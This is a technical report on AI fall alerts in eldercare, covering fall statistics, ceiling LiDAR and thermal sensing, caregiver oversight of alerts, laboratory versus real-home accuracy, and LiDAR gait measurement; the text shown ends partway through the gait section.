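# Human Oversight of AI Alerts in Eldercare: Fall Detection, Gait Analysis and Caregiver Judgement

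## Falls in old age and the path of an alert

A fall-alert system uses sensors and software to recognise when an older person may have fallen, and sends an alert to somebody who can help. Some of the systems that care homes and families use rely on a device the person wears, and others on equipment in the room, such as cameras, radar or pressure mats. LiDAR and thermal arrays can also detect falls from the ceiling, without taking an ordinary photograph. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected light, and a thermal array records, at low resolution, the heat that people and surfaces give off. Both can use edge processing, in which a small computer in the room or building analyses the signal so that the raw data need not leave the building.

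These systems keep a human in the loop because software makes mistakes and cannot physically help someone who has fallen. This means that a person must judge the output before it leads to action, or as it does so. That person is usually the caregiver, meaning the care assistant, nurse or relative who answers the alert in person. Some services also use a remote reviewer, who checks an image or other data and decides whether to pass the alert on.

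### What counts as a fall

The World Health Organization's *Ageing* defines a fall as an event that leaves a person inadvertently on the ground, the floor or some other lower level. A sensor cannot measure intention, so the caregiver has to distinguish falls from deliberate movements to the floor. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* (Bayen, 2021) studied wall-mounted cameras in six Californian homes for people with dementia. It was a before-and-after study of the same homes, with no randomly chosen comparison group, and some of the team worked for SafelyYou, which makes the system. The software registered a fall whenever any part of the body other than the feet touched the floor. Reviewers graded 272 of the recordings and classed 93 of them, about a third, as residents lowering themselves slowly and on purpose.

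Official definitions of a fall also change. According to AAPACN, an American association for nurses in long-term care, a 2025 change to the federal rules for nursing homes expanded the definition to include falls caused by an overwhelming external force, such as a push from another resident. A home's fall count can therefore rise without residents becoming less steady on their feet.

People differ widely on what counts as an injurious fall, so a percentage of "injurious falls" means little without knowing who judged the injury and by what standard. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026) used records that staff in English care homes had entered on a mobile app. Where staff recorded severity, they judged that 65% of falls caused no injury, 19% needed monitoring, 13% caused a minor injury and 2.5% a major one. *Robots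 in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) cites earlier work in which almost half of nursing-home falls caused an injury. Both papers' figures may be right for the data they come from.

### How often, where and when

The usual figure for care homes is about 1.7 falls per person-year, or one fall per resident every seven months. It holds up reasonably well, although the sources cited for it give slightly lower rates. Malinsky and colleagues attribute it to two older papers. The larger study, *Epidemiology of falls in residential aged care* (Rapp, Becker and colleagues, 2012), collected reports of every fall in 528 Bavarian nursing homes for a year. It counted more than 70,000 falls over 42,843 person-years, a rate of a little over 1.6 (2.18 for men and 1.49 for women). *Falls in the nursing home* (Rubenstein, Josephson and Robbins, 1994) reviewed the large studies of its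 day and reported a mean of 1.5 falls per bed per year. The exact figure of 1.70 appears in *Fall Prevention* (Jiang and Qiu, 2026), which summarises a 2025 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, and compares the figure with 0.65 for older people living in the community.

So 1.5 to 1.7 is a fair range for an average home. The variation between homes matters more: rates in Rubenstein's studies ranged from 0.2 to 3.6. Residents with dementia fall more often than others, and the 66 people in Bayen's study averaged 6.6 falls each in ten months, with one falling 49 times. Gertner's team report a rate of 1.25, but they matched 6,006 residents who had fallen with 6,006 who had not, so that rate can't be applied to a home's ordinary population.

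All these rates also include only falls that somebody noticed. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* describes a small camera pilot in which one resident fell, suffered a moderate head injury and got up without help. Staff learned of the fall only when they watched the video.

Rapp reported that about 75% of falls happened in residents' rooms and bathrooms combined, and 22% in common areas, but later authors quote the 75% as a figure for bedrooms. The difference matters to anyone buying a sensor, because a device on the bedroom ceiling doesn't cover the bathroom. Gertner's team counted the two separately and found 52% of falls in the bedroom, 13% in the bathroom and 15% in the lounge. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*, a nursing-home trial, reported 82% in the bedroom. A bedroom sensor might therefore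 cover anywhere from half to four fifths of a home's falls.

Most of these falls go unseen. In *The Flooring for Injury Prevention (FLIP) Study of compliant flooring*, a Canadian trial that counted falls in residents' rooms, 95% of 1,907 falls had no witness.

The sources disagree about when most falls happen. The homes in Rapp's study reported most falls between 10 am and midday and between 2 pm and 8 pm. In the English data, falls were most common in the morning. In the homes Bayen studied, 65% of falls in private spaces happened between 8 pm and 8 am, with a peak after 4 am. Differences in the residents and in how the studies divided the day probably explain some of the disagreement. Night falls deserve attention regardless, because fewer staff are on duty to find them.

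### Unable to get up, unable to call

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and collected details of each fall. Of the 265 falls, 83 happened in care homes or hospitals, and in all 83 the person needed help to get up. The person was alone in 66 of these falls and did not use a call bell in 62 of those 66, although every participant living in a care home had one.

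Some people who fell could not reach their alarm. One care-home resident spent over an hour crawling round her bed to get to the bell. Others, including some wearing a pendant alarm, preferred to manage alone or feared that calling for help would put them in hospital. Severe cognitive impairment was the only personal characteristic that predicted lying on the floor for an hour or more. The odds were about eight times higher for people with it, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to thirty times. These findings are the basic argument for a detector that works without anyone pressing a button.

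The figure of 83 out of 83 may be slightly too high, because staff may have nothing to report when a resident gets up unaided. Cameras catch some of those cases, but Bayen's team still found that residents could not stand up alone after 98% of falls.

### The long lie

A long lie is a long period on the floor after a fall. Researchers most often set the threshold at one hour, but the definition varies. Kubitza, Schneider and Reuschenbach (2023), in *Concept of the term long lie*, reviewed 22 studies and found thresholds as short as five minutes, and some definitions that gave no time.

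In Fleming and Brayne's study, 8% of falls in institutions led to an hour or more on the floor, compared with 13% in ordinary homes and 27% in sheltered housing, where people live alone in flats with a warden on call. These figures suggest that a detector would help more outside care homes than in them. The care homes in Bayen's study looked worse, though the sample was very small. Before staff received any live alerts, 8 of the 26 falls with usable video ended in more than an hour on the floor.

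The physical dangers of a long lie are pressure sores, dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and muscle breakdown that can damage the kidneys. How often they follow, and how soon, is much less certain. Fleming and Brayne found that people who had a long lie had about four times the odds of a serious injury, but a broken hip can itself prevent someone from getting up, so the injury may well have come first. *Getting up With Lateral Thinking* repeats a common claim that half of those who lie for over an hour die within six months, even if the fall itself did not hurt them. The claim comes from a study of 125 people, apparently a British one from 1981. Kubitza and colleagues count 20 people in that study who had lain that long, so the claim would rest on about ten deaths.

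*Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), the protocol for a large English study of long lies, describes the existing evidence as sparse and outdated, and the link with mortality as inconclusive. Kubitza's team found the clearest bodily harm in patients who had lain on the floor for most of a day or longer; it was less common where the average was two hours. These findings don't establish how much a resident benefits from spending ten minutes on the floor instead of forty. The shorter wait is still desirable because lying helpless on a floor is frightening.

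### One alert, step by step

Suppose that a resident with dementia slides off the edge of her bed at five in the morning and cannot get up.

The sensing step depends on somebody having decided, months earlier, to put a sensor in the resident's room. In Bayen's study, 66 of 193 residents took part. Relatives gave consent, but residents could still refuse, and the bathrooms had no cameras.

In the next step, recognition, software compares the signal with a rule or a learned pattern for a fall. People chose that rule, including how long a body must stay low before the software reacts. If that delay is short, a resident who kneels to look for a slipper sets off an alert, but a longer delay makes the woman by the bed wait longer for help.

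The system then sends an alert, which in Bayen's homes was a phone call. Malinsky's team planned a robot that would patrol bedrooms with an infrared camera and make a tablet ring at the nurses' station. A manager has to decide who receives alerts on each shift, and who is next in line when the first person is busy.

The caregiver now judges whether the alert is true and how urgent it is. In the robot project, staff would look through the camera, speak to the resident, and either act or dismiss the robot. A caregiver who receives only a room number has to walk there to find out. Alarm fatigue and automation bias can both cause errors at this step. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that needed no action. Automation bias is relying on the system's output, or on the absence of an alert, over other available evidence, as when a night worker hears a thud but doesn't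 check because the phone has not rung.

A caregiver who responds to an alert has to leave someone else in their care, and may need a colleague's help. In Bayen's recordings, residents stayed on the floor for an average of about seven minutes after the first staff member arrived, often because lifting them took more than one person.

Before lifting a resident who has fallen, staff assess whether she is hurt, whether it is safe to move her and whether she needs an ambulance. Kuczawski, Zwerger and colleagues interviewed 15 managers of English care homes for *Managing “long lies” after falls in care homes*, and most treated an emergency call as a last resort. When a home did call, the wait for the ambulance was the main reason residents spent a long time on the floor, and a faster alert would not shorten that wait. Managers thought their residents were given low priority because a care home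 counts as a "place of safety". They also received inconsistent advice about drinks and movement.

Someone then has to record the fall and decide how to classify it. Staff at the homes in Gertner's study left the severity of injury blank for more than a third of falls, and more often in homes that inspectors had rated "requires improvement". Gaps like these make it harder to show later that a system helped.

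The last step is to change the care plan. Preventing the next fall depends heavily on this step, and a home can take it without a sensor. Rubenstein's team concluded that a focused history and physical examination after a fall can usually identify its cause, such as a sedative, weak legs or a drop in blood pressure on standing. A nurse or doctor then decides what to change. Cochrane's *How effective are interventions designed to reduce falls in older people*, which covers 104 trials, found that programmes with several parts probably reduce falls when staff help to deliver them and fit them to the individual. For residents with dementia, Jiang and Qiu put the reduction at 39% across seven trials, with no apparent effect on fractures.

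### Detecting a fall, warning of one, reporting a change

The woman by the bed had already fallen. Detecting her fall can shorten her time on the floor, but it can prevent further falls only if someone uses the record to change her care.

Warning of a risky movement, such as leaving bed, is meant to prevent a fall, so its success should be measured by the number of falls. Transfers, such as moving from bed to chair, accounted for 41% of falls in the Bavarian homes. But the caregiver has to arrive before the resident falls, which may leave only seconds. Most trips out of bed also end safely, so even a correct warning will usually bring a caregiver to someone who would have been fine. In their plan, Malinsky's team set separate targets of 95% for recognising falls and 85% for recognising attempts to leave bed.

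A report of a slow change in walking does not require an immediate response. If a resident's steps have become shorter over three weeks, a nurse has days to look for an infection or a problem with a new drug. The hope is for earlier treatment, and perhaps fewer falls later. A system can do one of these jobs well and be useless at the others, so anyone claiming that it "works" should specify the outcome.

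### Measuring how good an alert is

Sensitivity is the share of real falls that the system detects. To measure it, researchers need to know about every fall, including those that staff missed. Specificity is the share of harmless events, such as sitting down heavily or making the bed, that set off no alert. Researchers can measure it easily in a laboratory, where they script the harmless events, but it is close to meaningless in a bedroom, where nobody knows how many such events occur in a day. The false-alarm rate avoids this problem by counting how many alerts per room per day occur without a fall.

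Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real falls. It comes closest to what a caregiver wants to know when an alert arrives. It depends on how common falls are as well as on the sensor, so the same device can score well in one home and badly in another.

High scores can also come from easy tests. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* (Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies of fall technology for people with dementia. Six had tested only healthy adults, many of them students acting out falls.

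The strongest evidence about alerts in care comes from cameras, radar, bed alarms and other sensors, rather than from ceiling LiDAR or thermal arrays. Evidence on thermal sensing is limited. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor* (2026) tested whether a system with edge processing would flag a person who stays on the floor, using 20 episodes of lying down.

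## How ceiling LiDAR and thermal sensors recognise a fall

LiDAR measures distances and a thermal array measures temperatures, several times a second. Software then has to infer from these readings whether somebody has fallen and is still on the floor.

### Measuring height with light

Each pulse of laser light from a LiDAR sensor has to travel to an object and back, so:

distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

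Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If the sensor is on a ceiling 2.5 m above the floor, the reflection from the floor arrives after about 16.7 nanoseconds. The reflection from the head of a 1.7 m tall person standing directly underneath arrives after about 5.3 nanoseconds.

Small ceiling sensors typically divide their view into an eight-by-eight grid and measure a distance for each cell. From a 2.5 m ceiling, a sensor with a 45-degree field of view covers a square of floor about 2.1 m wide (2 × 2.5 m × tan 22.5°), so each cell is about 26 cm wide at floor level. Subtracting each distance from the ceiling height gives a height map of the room. The outer cells point at a slant, so their readings must be corrected first, or the floor near the edge would appear up to 20 cm too low.

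An adult 1.7 m tall would look roughly like this in the height map:

| Position | Highest point above the floor | Pattern in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standing under the sensor | 1.7 m | Compact block, about four cells by two at the shoulders |
| Sitting on the floor | 0.9 m | Compact block with a low strip for the legs |
| Lying on the floor | 0.2 m | Low strip, about seven cells by two |
| Lying on a bed 50 cm high | 0.7 m | Raised strip, running past the edge of the grid |

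The sensor's view narrows towards the ceiling. At a height of 1.7 m it is only about 66 cm wide, so a person standing 60 cm from the centre has their feet inside the view and their head outside it. If that person falls, the software misses the start of the fall. Even at floor level, the sensor covers only 4.3 square metres, about a quarter of the 3.48 m by 4.97 m Japanese care room that Nakamura, Yamauchi and colleagues describe in *Detecting Falls and Slips in Wheelchair Users Using Low-Resolution Thermal Imaging*. A home would have to aim the sensor at the floor beside the bed, or install several.

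Simple LiDAR sensors are cheap. Nakamura's team ruled out LiDAR as too expensive to put in every room, but they meant scanners that produce detailed three-dimensional shapes. In *Utilising LiDAR for fall detection*, Frøvik, Malekzai and Øvsthus (2021) credited self-driving cars with making low-cost LiDAR available. In *Privacy-Preserving Bathroom Monitoring for Elderly Emergencies Using PIR and LiDAR Sensors*, Sidibé and Gersey (2025) built a bathroom monitor from a single-beam LiDAR sensor and a motion detector for less than $20.

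### Recording heat

All surfaces give off infrared radiation, and warmer ones give off more. Each pixel of a thermal array converts the radiation from one part of the room into a temperature, in darkness or daylight. An 8×8 array gives 64 temperatures per frame, and a 32×24 array gives 768. *TaFall* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an 80×62 array that costs about $10. With a 90 by 67 degree field of view, it would cover about 5.0 by 3.3 m from a 2.5 m ceiling, which is nearly all of the Japanese care room.

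In these thermal recordings, the head and bare limbs appear warmest, and clothing makes the torso look cooler. The pixels respond slowly, so a fast-moving body leaves a smear, which Li's software uses to help estimate speed and direction. A thermal array does not measure height, so a person asleep in bed and a person lying on the rug beside it look much the same from above. The software can tell them apart only if it has a record of where the bed is.

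Anything warm can cause a thermal sensor to make an error. A radiator that is always on causes few problems because the software can treat it as part of the room, but a fan heater that switches on at night creates a new warm shape near the floor. Sunlight creates a warm patch on the carpet that moves during the day. A mattress stays warm for a while after someone leaves it. A dog asleep beside the bed is warm, low and still, like a person who has fallen, and on a coarse grid its size may be the only difference.

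Most of this is inferred from how the sensor works, as there are few direct measurements. Nakamura's detector sometimes classified a person sitting on the bed as lying down, probably because of body heat left in the bedding. A similar error could make a resident appear to be in bed when she is on the floor. *The Methods of Fall Detection*, a literature review, describes a thermal system that reached 93% accuracy in controlled rooms but was sensitive to room temperature and objects in view. *P2MFDS* (2025) lists drastic temperature changes as a weakness of infrared sensing and uses radar and floor vibration in bathrooms instead.

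Li's team had better results in a bathroom, where their system detected all 25 staged falls and raised one false alarm. But the test was so small that a system that misses one fall in ten would still have about a 7% chance of detecting them all.

Thermal sensors can also fail to detect a person. Clothes and blankets block heat, and a hot room reduces the contrast between body and floor. Some thermal cameras also pause to recalibrate. The one that Junca and Junca (2026) used for *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* paused for 1.8 seconds about 28 times an hour. A fall could begin and end during a pause, although the person would still be on the floor when recording resumed.

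### From readings to an alert

Before the software can recognise the woman who slides off her bed at five in the morning, it has to remove the room's own heat or shape from the readings. In *Human Sensing Using Low Resolution Thermopile Sensors*, a doctoral thesis on thermal arrays, Ma (2026) recorded an empty room for two hours and averaged the 72,000 readings from each pixel. Ma then subtracted that average from every later reading, which left only the heat that was not there when the room was empty. LiDAR software can do the same with heights.

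A fixed background goes out of date when somebody moves an armchair or turns up the heating. Software can update it continuously, but then a person who lies still for long enough may become part of it. Radar has particular trouble with stillness because it depends heavily on movement. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (Trinh, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven volunteers lay still in a furnished room at a care facility. The manufacturer's method located them in 82% of frames on average, and the team's own method in 92%. At its worst, the manufacturer's method located the person in 27% of frames, compared with 40% for the team's method in the same case. LiDAR should do better, because a motionless person still rises about 20 cm above the floor.

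Next, the software groups neighbouring cells that differ from the background into one shape and follows it from frame to frame. This is fairly easy with one person in the room, but harder when a caregiver is kneeling beside a resident to put her shoes on. Nakamura's team trained their posture detector on images that never contained more than one person.

The software then calculates features, which are numbers that describe the shape and its movement. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ToF Sensor-Based Fall Detection for Elderly Care*, explain how this works for an 8×8 LiDAR sensor on a bathroom ceiling. ("ToF" stands for time of flight, the principle of timing reflected light.) When somebody enters, the system starts to store a rolling record of about 20 seconds. If a person-sized object appears at floor level, the software goes back through the record and traces the path of the head. Above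 about 1 m, it takes the highest moving point as the head; below that, it takes the point furthest from the feet. It divides the descent into five stages and calculates three features for each:

- the downward speed of the head
- the distance the head has moved sideways
- the number of cells the body fills

Downward speed is simple to calculate but can be misleading in old age. At ten frames a second, a head that is 12 cm lower than in the previous frame is dropping at 1.2 m per second. Wei's team point out that weak people may sink to the floor gradually, so they designed their system to start from the body on the floor. However, when they tuned the classifier, they gave extra weight to downward speed in the last two stages, so a slow slide off the bed could still look like a deliberate lie-down.

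Nakamura's team used speed to judge urgency. In 19 days, they recorded five slips and no falls in the care room. The slips typically happened when the resident sat down in an unbraked wheelchair and it rolled away. The fastest slip took 2.8 seconds, so the team labelled any descent of up to two seconds an emergency and anything slower a "caution". Speed may be a reasonable guide to the force of the impact, but it doesn't indicate whether the person can get up. The woman by the bed, for example, would get a "caution" even though she would need somebody to lift her.

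Li's team tried to measure loss of balance itself. A standing person is stable while their centre of mass is above their base of support, roughly the area enclosed by the feet. The software estimates joint positions from the thermal image and uses them to calculate a continuous margin of balance, which it learned to do from motion-capture recordings. In principle this separates a fall from sitting down heavily, which is also fast, but it requires a good estimate of the joints from a very coarse image.

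A classifier turns the features into a decision. It can be a model trained on examples, as in Wei's system, or a set of fixed thresholds. Sidibé and Gersey chose thresholds, which are easy to read and change. Their LiDAR beam points at the toilet from a side wall. If the beam measures more than 150 cm, meaning nobody is in front of it, and the motion detector registers nothing for three minutes, the system records a suspected fall. After ten minutes it raises an alert.

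But an empty bathroom produces the same two readings. A burst of movement as the person leaves separates the two cases, but a fall outside the beam could produce the same burst. Sidibé and Gersey justify the focus on bathrooms by claiming that over 80% of older people's household falls happen there, and *P2MFDS* makes a similar claim. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the 13% in English care-home records.

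Most systems then wait to confirm that the person stays down. A single frame is too unreliable to justify an alert, so Trinh's team propose requiring detection in a large share of frames over, for example, 20 seconds. Wei's system does not need to wait because it uses stored data from the descent. *Privacy-Preserving Approach for Early Detection of Long-Lie Incidents* (2025), a study from Leeds, used a thermal camera and a 15-minute timer. The researchers chose a long wait to limit false alarms, and it is easy to change.

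The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the timer's length. In the Leeds system, a change of more than 15% in the angle of the body counts as movement and resets the timer, so crawling counts as recovery. A care-home resident in Fleming and Brayne's study spent over an hour crawling round her bed to reach the bell, and the system might never have raised an alert for her. It also treats a badly obstructed view as movement. The researchers acknowledge that both choices could make the system miss long lies.

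### Combining distance and heat

In several common situations, one sensor can provide information that the other misses. A duvet on the floor may be as high and long as a person lying down, but a thermal array will show that it is cold once it has lost the warmth of the bed. A fan heater makes a warm patch in the thermal image, but LiDAR will show that nothing the size of a person is lying there. LiDAR can also distinguish a person on the bed from one on the floor, and can still register someone whose blanket hides their heat.

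Strong sunlight can interfere with LiDAR by adding background light. The LiDAR sensor in Taramasco et al. (2025), *Multimodal dataset for sensor fusion in fall detection*, records the background light in each cell and marks the cells where it cannot measure a distance. Software could use these records to decide when to rely more on thermal data.

Neither LiDAR nor thermal sensors can detect a person behind a wardrobe. When Junca and Junca placed their thermal camera low behind a bed, all 17 falls they staged over two days ended out of its view. A second sensor helps most if it has a different viewpoint. In Ma's experiments, adding a second thermal array to the ceiling left accuracy at about 93%, while pairing a ceiling array with a wall array raised it to about 98%.

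Engineers can feed the raw readings from both sensors into a single classifier, which can then learn patterns that neither sensor shows alone, such as a warm shape that drops 1.5 m in a second. But the readings have to match in time and position. In Taramasco's set-up, the LiDAR recorded ten frames a second and the thermal array 2.6, so a one-second fall would produce about ten distance maps and only two or three heat maps. To line up the recordings, participants flapped their arms, which made a spike in every signal. A combined classifier also needs training examples from both sensors, and may fail if one of them stops working.

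The alternative is to classify each sensor's data separately and then combine the results with a rule. Suppose that each sensor detects 90% of falls and that their errors are independent. If either can raise an alert, together they detect 99% of falls, because both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, but the caregiver also receives both sensors' false alarms. If both must agree, they detect only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of falls, with far fewer false alarms. Real errors are not independent, since the same bed blocks both light and heat, so the gain from the "either" rule will be smaller.

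Junca and Junca's system can miss a fall because it usually needs evidence from both sound and movement. It multiplies a score for sound by a score for movement, and normally runs a closer check only when the result is high enough. Very large movements can trigger the check alone, but Junca and Junca acknowledge that a quiet, slow collapse in a busy room does not.

No study seems to have directly compared the two methods for LiDAR and thermal sensors, and Ma describes combinations of different sensor types as largely unexplored. Sidibé and Gersey report that their combination produced fewer spurious signals than either sensor alone, but none of their five experiments used one sensor on its own. For a care home, it seems safer to start with a separate verdict from each sensor, because staff can find out which one caused a false alert, and one can keep working if the other breaks.

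### Processing the data in the building

Edge processing should shorten the delay before an alert, but the difference is small compared with other waits, such as a timer of ten or 15 minutes. When Junca and Junca sent short clips to a commercial AI model in the cloud, the median review took eight seconds. A more practical benefit is that a local system can still recognise falls when the internet connection fails, provided the alert travels over the building's own network.

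The privacy argument is stronger. *An Indoor-Monitoring LiDAR Sensor for Patients with Alzheimer Disease* notes that cloud processing means sharing personal images with third parties, and that this may make patients reluctant to accept monitoring. The Leeds researchers ran their whole system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. Li's more elaborate software ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, which could also stay in the building but is not a cheap device that could be fitted to every ceiling.

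Shao, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Dignity-Aware AI*, propose training devices in different homes together by sharing updates to their models instead of recordings. They warn that even these updates can leak personal information. They have built a room intended to use LiDAR, but all their results so far come from body-worn motion sensors.

A lower resolution also protects privacy, but it can cause an AI model to miss more falls. Ma compared images of the same person and judged that an 80×60 thermal image might feel intrusive, whereas an 8×8 image would not. When Junca and Junca reduced their laboratory recordings from 32×24 to 8×6 pixels, the share of falls that the AI model recognised dropped from about two thirds to 34%.

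The main drawback of edge processing is that it can make past events hard to check. If the device stores only its verdicts, a manager cannot tell whether last night's alert was false, and nobody can look for falls that the system missed. Junca and Junca kept their raw recordings, which helped when they found that an afternoon of staged falls was missing from the project's records. They discovered the gap because the AI model had flagged four of the falls, and they could then go back and label every clip from that day.

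A compromise is to save a few seconds of low-resolution data around each alert, which would be a small change from the rolling record in Wei's system. A caregiver or remote reviewer could then check false alerts. This would not help with missed falls, because they trigger no recording. To find those, a home needs either careful reports from staff or continuous recording, with consent, for a trial period.

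### What the laboratory studies found

The studies differ so much in their set-up that their scores do not form a ranking.

| Study | Sensor and position | People and events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taramasco et al. | 8×8 LiDAR and radar on the ceiling; thermal array on a desk | Ten adults, average age about 25; ten types of fall onto mats | A dataset for building detectors |
| Wei and colleagues | 8×8 LiDAR on a bathroom ceiling | Number of people not given; 40 falls and 40 deliberate lie-downs | 98.41% accuracy |
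| Sidibé and Gersey | Single-beam LiDAR and motion detector on a bathroom wall | Five scripted scenarios | Expected result in all five |
| Ma | One to six 8×8 thermal arrays on the ceiling and walls | Ten adults aged 20 to 40, holding poses | 92.5% to 99.2% accuracy |
| *Privacy-Preserving Approach for Early Detection of Long-Lie Incidents* | Thermal camera on a tripod | Ten healthy adults; 320 falls and 150 daily activities | 98% accuracy |
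| Nakamura and colleagues | Thermal camera 1.93 m above the floor | One person; scored on 11 falls and slips | All 11 detected; 9 graded correctly for urgency |
| Li and colleagues | 80×62 thermal array | 35 people; more than 3,000 falls | 98.26% of falls detected |

Some of the high scores depend on very few events. Wei's team, who work for the lighting company Signify, had 80 events and tested on 16 at a time. They reached 98.41% after adjusting the classifier but did not test the adjusted version on new falls. Nakamura's team compared 12 combinations of features on the same 11 events and highlighted the best. Each of the other 11 combinations missed an event or produced a false detection, so luck may have played a part in the perfect score.

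Ma's test was stricter in one respect, because the classifier had not been trained on data from the five people in it. But the participants only stood, sat on the floor or lay in various positions for 30 seconds at a time, near the centre of a clear 3 m by 3 m area, and none of them fell. With a single ceiling sensor, the classifier was wrong about 7% of the time, and its false detections were mostly of people sitting on the floor. At ten frames a second, that error rate would make the system unusable without a timer.

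Li's study is by far the largest, and it also ran in three bedrooms and a living room for 27 days. It reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% in those homes but not the number of false alerts per room per day, so the number a caregiver would see depends on how often the system makes a decision. At one decision a minute, the rate would mean one false alert in about 55 days. The software runs 20 times a second, and if each run counted as a separate decision, the rate would mean about 22 false alerts a day. The team considers the rate low enough for unattended use, which suggests the true figure is closer to one in 55 days.

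### From staged falls to real residents

Junca and Junca, who work for Senecta, a company developing a home monitor, tested how well laboratory training transfers to a real home. They used a public set of thermal recordings in which six adults aged 27 to 37 acted out 15 types of fall. Two conventional detectors trained on these recordings recognised nearly every fall by people left out of the training data. In an occupied bedroom, the same detectors raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day. The camera and its position had changed along with the room, so the new setting does not account for all of the decline. A care home that buys a finished product may face all three changes.

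The cloud AI model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the opposite problem. It raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life in that room, but it recognised only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could record. Its instructions included a one-sentence rule that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Without that rule, it recognised all nine falls but also classified people who lay down on purpose as having fallen. Even in this home test, the falls were staged and took place in one room.

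Real falls are rare, so few researchers have recorded many. The best comparison that Junca and Junca cite comes from wearable motion sensors, where thirteen published methods detected 57% of 29 real falls on average, with between three and 85 false alarms a day. Those figures do not transfer directly to a ceiling sensor, but they show how much performance can drop outside the laboratory.

Volunteers cannot fall realistically, because they expect the fall and land on a mat. But a detector that looks only for a person on the floor does not depend on how they got there, and Ma expects little difference between a young volunteer and an older resident once they are lying down. This is a good argument for systems that use posture and a timer over systems that rely on the movement of the fall. Posture-based systems also suit residents who slide down slowly.

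In Ma's tests, sensitivity dropped to between 67% and 82% when the classifiers had trained only on people in shorts and short sleeves and the test group wore long sleeves and trousers. Training on the long clothes and testing on the short ones gave 86% to 98%. A dressing gown or a blanket pulled down from the bed could plausibly reduce sensitivity more than long sleeves do. Residents can also end up curled on their side or half under the bed after a fall. A supplier should therefore train and test with the clothing and furniture of an actual care room.

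Khanna and colleagues describe the same gap in their November 2026 review of dementia studies, contrasting accuracies of 95% to 100% in simulations with "more modest" results in people with dementia. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the high figures are for detecting a fall that has just happened, while the modest ones, with sensitivities of about 72%, are for the harder task of predicting falls over the following weeks or months.

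The review has very little direct evidence on detecting real falls as they happen. In a three-month pilot of a commercial radar system in a nursing home, the 13 residents with the device had one fall in total, which the system detected. None of the review's 13 studies used a sensor that the review describes as LiDAR.

No study from 2026 or earlier appears to have tested ceiling LiDAR and thermal sensing together on real falls. Taramasco's dataset comes closest, but it was recorded with a desk-mounted thermal array and young volunteers. Developers are still trying other combinations. In October 2026, pressetext's *KI passt künftig daheim auf ältere Menschen auf* reported on a prototype from Nottingham Trent University that uses radar, heat sensors and smart plugs. A home that installs LiDAR and thermal sensors together should keep its own count of falls, including those that staff discover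 without an alert.

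## Measuring gait and predicting falls from it

A sensor installed to detect falls also records the resident whenever she walks across the room. Over several weeks, these recordings could show a change in her gait while there is still time to treat the cause. Measuring gait is harder than recognising a person on the floor, because the changes that matter may be only a few centimetres per second in walking speed.

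### From leg positions to gait measures

*A Transferable Lidar-Based Method to Conduct Contactless Assessments of Gait Parameters* (Single, Bruhin and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard measures below. The averages come from 30 healthy adults walking at a comfortable pace.

| Measure | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Step length | Distance from the landing of one foot to the next landing of the other | 61 cm |
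| Stride length | Distance between two successive landings of the same foot | 122 cm |
| Stride time | Time between those two landings | 1.17 seconds |
| Cadence | Steps per minute | 105 |
| Gait speed | Distance walked per second | 107 cm/s |

Speed is roughly step length times cadence (61 cm × 105 steps per minute ÷ 60 ≈ 107 cm/s). A resident can slow down by taking shorter steps or fewer steps per minute, and speed alone does not show which.

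Variability is how much a measure changes from one stride to the next. A common formula divides the standard deviation by the mean, so strides of 90, 100 and 110 cm have a variability of 10%. Khanna and colleagues list greater variability between strides as one of the ways dementia alters walking.

Single's team obtained these measures with scanners that sweep a laser beam horizontally around the room at shin height, 40 times a second. Each leg appears as a short arc of points. Botros, Gyger and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Contactless Gait Assessment in Home-like Environments* that a leg 10 cm thick returns about 45 points from one metre away, but only four or five from ten metres.

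The software first removes the points that belong to furniture, as ceiling systems do, although Single's version does not need a recording of the empty room. It then groups the remaining points into two legs. If one leg hides the other, the software estimates the hidden leg's position from its recent movement.

Next, the software calculates the speed of each leg. A leg moves quickly as it swings forward and almost stops while its foot is on the ground, so a graph of its speed has a peak and a valley for every stride. The software marks a landing in the valley after each large peak. It calculates every measure in the table from the times and positions of these landings. Single used a peak detector with fixed settings, which could be a problem with residents who shuffle, because their peaks would be lower.

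### Accuracy in healthy adults

Three studies compared LiDAR with an established way of measuring gait. The Swiss teams used a pressure-sensitive walkway, a mat that registers each footfall. *Development and Validation of 2D-LiDAR-Based Gait Analysis Instrument and Algorithm* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2021) used motion capture, in which cameras follow markers on the body.

| Study | Height of the LiDAR | People in the comparison | Length | Speed |
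|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single and colleagues | Three scanners at 25 cm | 30 | Stride error 2.9 cm; correlation 0.97 | Error 1.9 cm/s; correlation 0.99 |
| Botros and colleagues | Three at 25 cm, one at 125 cm | 25 | Stride error 3.8 cm; correlation 0.99 | Error 5.3 cm/s; correlation 0.98 |
| Yoon and colleagues | One at ankle height | 4 | Step correlation 0.96 | Correlation 0.99 |

In Single's study, 15 of the 45 participants walked along an office corridor with motion sensors on their feet, which checked the timing of their steps but not the length. On the walkway, the LiDAR system counted all 594 steps correctly, and every measure had a correlation of at least 0.94.

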